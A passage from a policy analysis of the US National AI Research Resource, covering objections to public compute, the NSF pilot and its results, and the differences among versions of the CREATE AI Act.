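Another objection is that public money for compute could strengthen the companies it is supposed to balance. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which study the social effects of technology, argued in a joint comment to the Task Force in 2021 that a NAIRR built on commercial cloud services would entrench the largest technology companies. They also doubted that wider access to compute would make AI more democratic. The five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute all signed the July 2023 letter in favour of the Task Force's plan, which gives the objection some support.

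Donated credits carry a similar risk, because a laboratory that builds its software around one company's free service may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. Renting is also a costly way to provide steady access. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The buyer's electricity and staff costs would narrow that difference, and renting makes more sense for a short burst of work.

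In reply, the AAU favours using both. It calls computing from industry "crucial" but also supports public centres. Since the two would compete for the same NAIRR awards, any increase in reliance on the cloud companies would depend on how much of the money those companies won and whether researchers could easily move their work elsewhere. The AAU has not asked for a limit on the commercial share.

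Publicly owned machines would still leave universities dependent on a few chip companies. AI Now's *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and West, 2023) examines this wider problem. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips. The NAIRR would be far too small a customer to change this concentration.

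### Who would gain

The AAU's members would be among the main beneficiaries of the policy it recommends, though some are already well-resourced. Stanford HAI lists nine universities among the top 20 producers of notable AI models between 2014 and 2025, and six of them belong to the AAU: Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Washington, MIT and New York University.

The argument may be right even though AAU members would benefit from it. Stanford can be rich by academic standards and still have too few chips for some kinds of research, and an AAU member's cluster may be of little use to a chemist who has to queue behind the computer scientists. But the members' self-interest is a reason to look closely at how the NAIRR would allocate computing time. Peer review could easily favour established laboratories, which have more experience of large projects and more staff to write proposals. Brookings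 has warned that AI research could remain concentrated in the places and communities that already have access. If most of the time went to AAU members, the NAIRR might produce excellent science, but the argument from unequal access would be much weaker.

A professor at a liberal arts college with four graphics cards has a better claim on public compute than most people at Stanford. The Task Force's plan would serve both, but the AAU's requests do not include a minimum share for non-member institutions.

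### Whether the benefit justifies the cost

The AAU told the White House in December 2025 that $440 million a year for the NAIRR was a "smart and sound investment", again citing the growth that AI-enabled science might bring. But companies, existing computing centres and cheaper commercial models would produce some of that growth without the NAIRR.

If the NAIRR reached the Task Force's goal of 150,000 users, $440 million a year would come to about $2,900 per user annually. If it could serve only the 42,000 or so users implied by the Task Force's estimate of need, the figure would be about $10,500. Both are much less than the $85,000 price of a machine with four A100s. Sharing also lets one group use the chips while another analyses its results.

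A low cost per user does not prove good value, however, because Congress could spend the same money on research grants, doctoral students or better data. In CSET's survey, the researchers who used the most compute were more likely to rank additional compute as their top budget priority, and respondents held a range of views on government-provided resources. The case for the NAIRR is therefore strongest where a shortage of chips is clearly holding back research, and weaker where a laboratory mainly needs people.

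In its reply to the senators, the AAU listed several ways to measure scientific progress, including citations, new drug treatments and start-up companies, but it did not apply any of them to the NAIRR. Some of the NAIRR's planned evaluation budget could pay for a comparison between researchers who narrowly won computing time and those who narrowly missed it. This would be much better evidence of the NAIRR's value than the size of the compute gap.

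## The pilot and the CREATE AI Act

President Biden ordered a NAIRR pilot in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, but the order could not appropriate money. NSF therefore assembled the pilot mostly from computers, data and software that its partners already had. At the launch in January 2024, the partners were 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profit groups and foundations, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*.

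### How researchers use it

A researcher or lecturer in the United States picks a resource on the pilot's website and applies for an allocation, such as time on a supercomputer or credit with a cloud company. At first, only some of the resources were open to applicants, and the NSF planned a broader call for spring 2024. The website now offers browser-based tools and allocations of different sizes, according to Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*.

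The pilot began with six national supercomputers. Two of them, Frontera and Lonestar6, belong to the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin (TACC 2024). Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its cloud platform, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Other offers were much smaller. Anthropic, for example, gave 10 climate change researchers access to its Claude model. Federal agencies mostly contributed data and expertise, though the Department of Energy also offered time on its Summit supercomputer. By 2026 the NSF listed 13 other agencies and 28 outside partners.

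The NSF divides the pilot into four areas. The main one gives researchers access to computing, and the others cover teaching, shared data and models, and research on sensitive data. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead the sensitive-data area, NAIRR Secure, which is still partly an exploration of how the Task Force's secure zone could work.

### Access and results

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reported in 2026 that the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. In September the NSF reported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported about 900 research teams and educators over two and a half years. The three figures use different units, so they do not give an exact rate of growth.

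These figures all measure access to computing time, data or teaching tools, regardless of the results. Even if each of the 900 teams had ten members, the teams and students together would total about 15,000 people. The Task Force's first goal was to provide enough computing for 50,000 people a year.

Researchers at Cornell University, an AAU member, used a start-up allocation from the pilot for KnotGym, a project that trains and tests AI models in a simulated 3D world of ropes and knots. A model looks at images of a rope and tries to untie a knot, tie one, or turn one knot into another. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex, a useful finding for anyone who wants robots to handle soft objects. The researchers presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

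Some of the NSF's other examples have not yet produced the benefits it hopes for. Researchers at UC San Diego, for instance, are developing a model to help plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and the NSF says it could eventually help patients. At Stevens Institute of Technology, Feng Liu told Government Technology that the pilot had cut training time from a few weeks to a few days and helped his group finish a paper on diagnosing epilepsy. His account is good evidence that the computing was useful, though it comes from one researcher.

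Stevens, Middle Tennessee State University and the University of Louisiana at Lafayette all have projects in the pilot, and none is an AAU member. The pilot therefore reaches beyond the richest research universities. A breakdown of computing time by institution would better show how far, since one large project can use as much time as hundreds of small ones.

Demand for computing appears to exceed supply. According to Government Technology, a shortage of GPUs limits both groups of users that Purdue's Preston Smith described, experienced supercomputer users and scientists new to AI. The size of the gap is harder to judge because the NSF's progress announcements give the number of projects it supported but not the number of applications it turned down. Another obstacle is that many researchers do not know what the pilot offers or which resource to try first, according to Sandra Gesing, who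 heads an association of research software engineers.

### The pilot's money and the Task Force's $440 million

The pilot is much smaller than the resource the AAU wants Congress to fund. Seven of the outside partners put a dollar value on their pledges in the NSF's list. These pledges add up to about $57 million for the whole pilot, including $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft. The total equals about 13 per cent of one year of the Task Force's budget. The pilot is worth more than this because the total leaves out many contributions with no stated value, including the government's supercomputers.

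One partner pledged a million GPU-hours of computing time. The Task Force's first goal was at least 48 million hours a year on machines with four GPUs each, or 192 million GPU-hours a year. The pledge would cover about 0.5 per cent of that.

Companies also choose what to give. A gift of credits for one company's cloud suits only some projects, and the company can decline to renew it. Under the Task Force's plan, the government would instead have paid for computing through competitive six-year awards.

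### From Biden's pilot to Trump's programme

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the pilot continued because the NSF had other legal authority to run it and the new administration chose to keep it. At the launch, the NSF had put "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" first, along with health care and the environment. Its current list of goals starts with faster discovery and a larger AI workforce, and ends with interpretability, security and trust. The NSF also presents the NAIRR as part of Trump's AI Action Plan.

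According to Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. Four months before then, the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) set a deadline of 4 February 2026 for full proposals, so the pilot had to last until the NSF could choose a winning bid.

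In September 2026 the NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego to run the NAIRR Operations Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. Both universities belong to the AAU. The Operations Center will build a single national portal, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the permanent programme. Its role is close to that of the Task Force's Operating Entity, for which the Task Force allowed about $60 million a year. The NSF award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year.

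The two centres also supply computing to the pilot, so they will coordinate a system in which they are providers. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, served on the Task Force. None of this is improper, and few organizations in the country have run computing services on this scale. But the Task Force's concern about conflicts of interest now applies in practice, and the operations centre will need clear rules on how it directs users to its own machines.

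On 4 August 2026, the NSF announced another part of the programme, the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. This is a $100 million initiative to set up groups of universities, state and local governments, companies and foundations that share computing. The NSF will support up to 10 hubs at first, with no more than one per state or region. It will pay for coordination, technical staff and teacher training, while the partners contribute to building and running the computers. The NSF encourages hubs to connect to the NAIRR but does not require it.

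The hubs reverse the Task Force's priorities. Under its plan, $375 million of the $440 million a year would have gone to providers, mostly for computing. Funding for the hubs and the operations centre goes mainly to people and organization. This could work well in a state with a generous government or a wealthy local donor, but badly elsewhere. The NSF does buy computers through other programmes, including a large new facility led by the Texas centre. Still, even if the NSF spent the entire $100 million for the hubs in one year, that and the operations centre's $7 million would total less than a quarter of what the AAU has asked for each year.

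### Two Congresses and several bills

Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, introduced the first CREATE AI Act, S. 2714, on 27 July 2023, with one other Democrat and two Republicans. Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the House version, H.R. 5077. On 17 December 2024, a month after the second sign-on letter, the Senate commerce committee sent S. 2714 to the full Senate with an entirely new text (U.S. Senate, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, 2024). Both bills lapsed when the Congress ended less than three weeks later.

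Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House as H.R. 2385 on 26 March 2025. The same four senators reintroduced it in the Senate as S. 4441 on 29 April 2026, this time with Todd Young, a Republican, as the lead sponsor.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. By then the bill had 35 sponsors, 26 Democrats and nine Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*. The committee first adopted a replacement text from Obernolte, which it described as making "conforming and technical changes", and an amendment to ensure that NAIRR resources work together.

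The committee's top Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, hoped the House would take up the bill before the Congress ended, according to her office. LegiScan's record showed no further action by September, and neither chamber is known to have passed the bill by early December 2026. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse for a second time.

Congress could also write the NAIRR into law as part of a larger bill. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has a section on the NAIRR. The draft also covers the regulation of advanced AI, jobs and cybersecurity, and would override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Including a popular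 research programme might help such a bill pass, but a dispute over states' powers that has little to do with research might also delay the programme.

### What the bill would require

Every version would give the NSF a year to establish the NAIRR and require it to set up a Program Management Office. The versions differ mainly in how much they prescribe beyond that. The table compares the House and Senate bills now before Congress, as introduced, with the two texts from the previous Congress.

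| | S. 2714, 2023 | Committee text, 2024 | H.R. 2385, 2025 | S. 4441, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets strategy | Group of agencies led by the White House science office | NSF office, after consulting other agencies | Group of agencies led by the White House science office | NSF office |
| Outside operator | One Operating Entity | One Operating Entity | One Operating Entity | One or more organizations, as needed |
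| Priority for safety and ethics projects | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside contributions | In kind | In kind | In kind, plus private cash, services and property | In kind, including from states |
| Sum authorized | None | None | None | None |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) is close to the Task Force's design. A White House-led subcommittee would approve the operating plan and help choose the Operating Entity. The NAIRR would have to offer at least computing, data, teaching materials and places to test AI systems. The computing would have to include commercial cloud services and machines on providers' own sites. However, all of this is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so these requirements would not guarantee any particular amount of computing.

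H.R. 2385 would also reserve a "significant percentage" of computing for projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security or other matters of public interest, and give those projects priority when demand exceeded supply. The bill does not define the percentage. It omits some of the 2023 language, including references to groups underrepresented in science and the aim of developing "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI.

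The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) is much shorter. It has no White House subcommittee, no reserved share for safety work and no ethics review of projects. The NSF office would write the budget and the rules, and could hand tasks to outside organizations that it chose by open competition. This arrangement would fit the operations centre that the NSF has since set up. H.R. 2385 might require a new competition, because the White House-led group would have to help choose the Operating Entity.

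The two bills have similar rules on who could use the resource. Researchers, teachers and students in the United States would qualify through a university, a non-profit organization, a federal agency or research centre, or a small business with federal funding. People who work for the governments of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia would not. Researchers based at the AAU's two Canadian members would not qualify either. Neither bill reserves computing time for less wealthy universities.

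Both bills would let the NSF charge fees, provided there was also a free tier. The NSF could keep the money and, under S. 4441, spend it without a further appropriation. This would give the NAIRR a little income of its own, but high fees would exclude the researchers who most need shared computing.

### The bill and the AAU's two requests

The CREATE AI Act would meet the AAU's request for authorization but leave its request for full funding open. Unlike the Task Force's draft bill, none of the four texts in the table authorizes any sum. Congress could still appropriate the full amount for the NAIRR under any of them, but the AAU would have no figure in the law to cite when asking for it.

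At the pilot's launch, IBM's research director said the company had endorsed the CREATE AI Act and argued for full funding of the NAIRR. The AAU could also support both, but it would have to argue for the funding separately.

Obernolte and Beyer presented the lack of new spending as an advantage, saying private donations would let the NAIRR succeed "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". The Computing Research Association, which reported their comments, worried that if Congress passed the bill without any money, the NSF would have to run the NAIRR out of its existing budget, and that donations were unlikely to make up the difference. It asked whether a programme without federal support was prudent at all.

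The AAU has the same reason to worry, since its members depend on NSF research grants. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027, even though the government has pledged $5 billion for AI in science. If the NSF's share of the new money were large enough, the agency could pay for the NAIRR without hurting other research.

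### Is a law still worth having?

Most importantly, a law would require the NSF to keep running the NAIRR, which it now does by choice. That would make it easier for universities to hire staff and plan around the service, and for companies to commit for longer than a pilot. A law would also require an annual public report, which could include the figures on rejected applications and use by institution that the NSF's announcements lack.

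The case for a law looked stronger in 2024, when the pilot depended on a president who was about to leave office. The pilot has since continued under a new administration and past its planned end, and has gained an operations centre with a five-year award. A legal duty would also achieve little without funding, because the NSF could comply with a small portal and a few donated credits. A detailed law could tie the NAIRR to a 2023 design while AI keeps changing, though this applies much more to H.R. 2385 than to S. 4441.

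On balance, a short law would still be useful, because support from one administration doesn't guarantee support from the next. But a large appropriation for the existing programme would help researchers more, and Congress could provide that without passing the CREATE AI Act.

Money and the legislative calendar have slowed the bill more than open opposition has. The Computing Research Association blamed the budget climate for the missing funding level, and thought in 2025 that the bill would have to join a broader package to advance. The law that created the Task Force passed as part of the annual defence bill. A unanimous committee vote shows that members of both parties like the idea of the NAIRR, but they did not have to agree on how much to spend.
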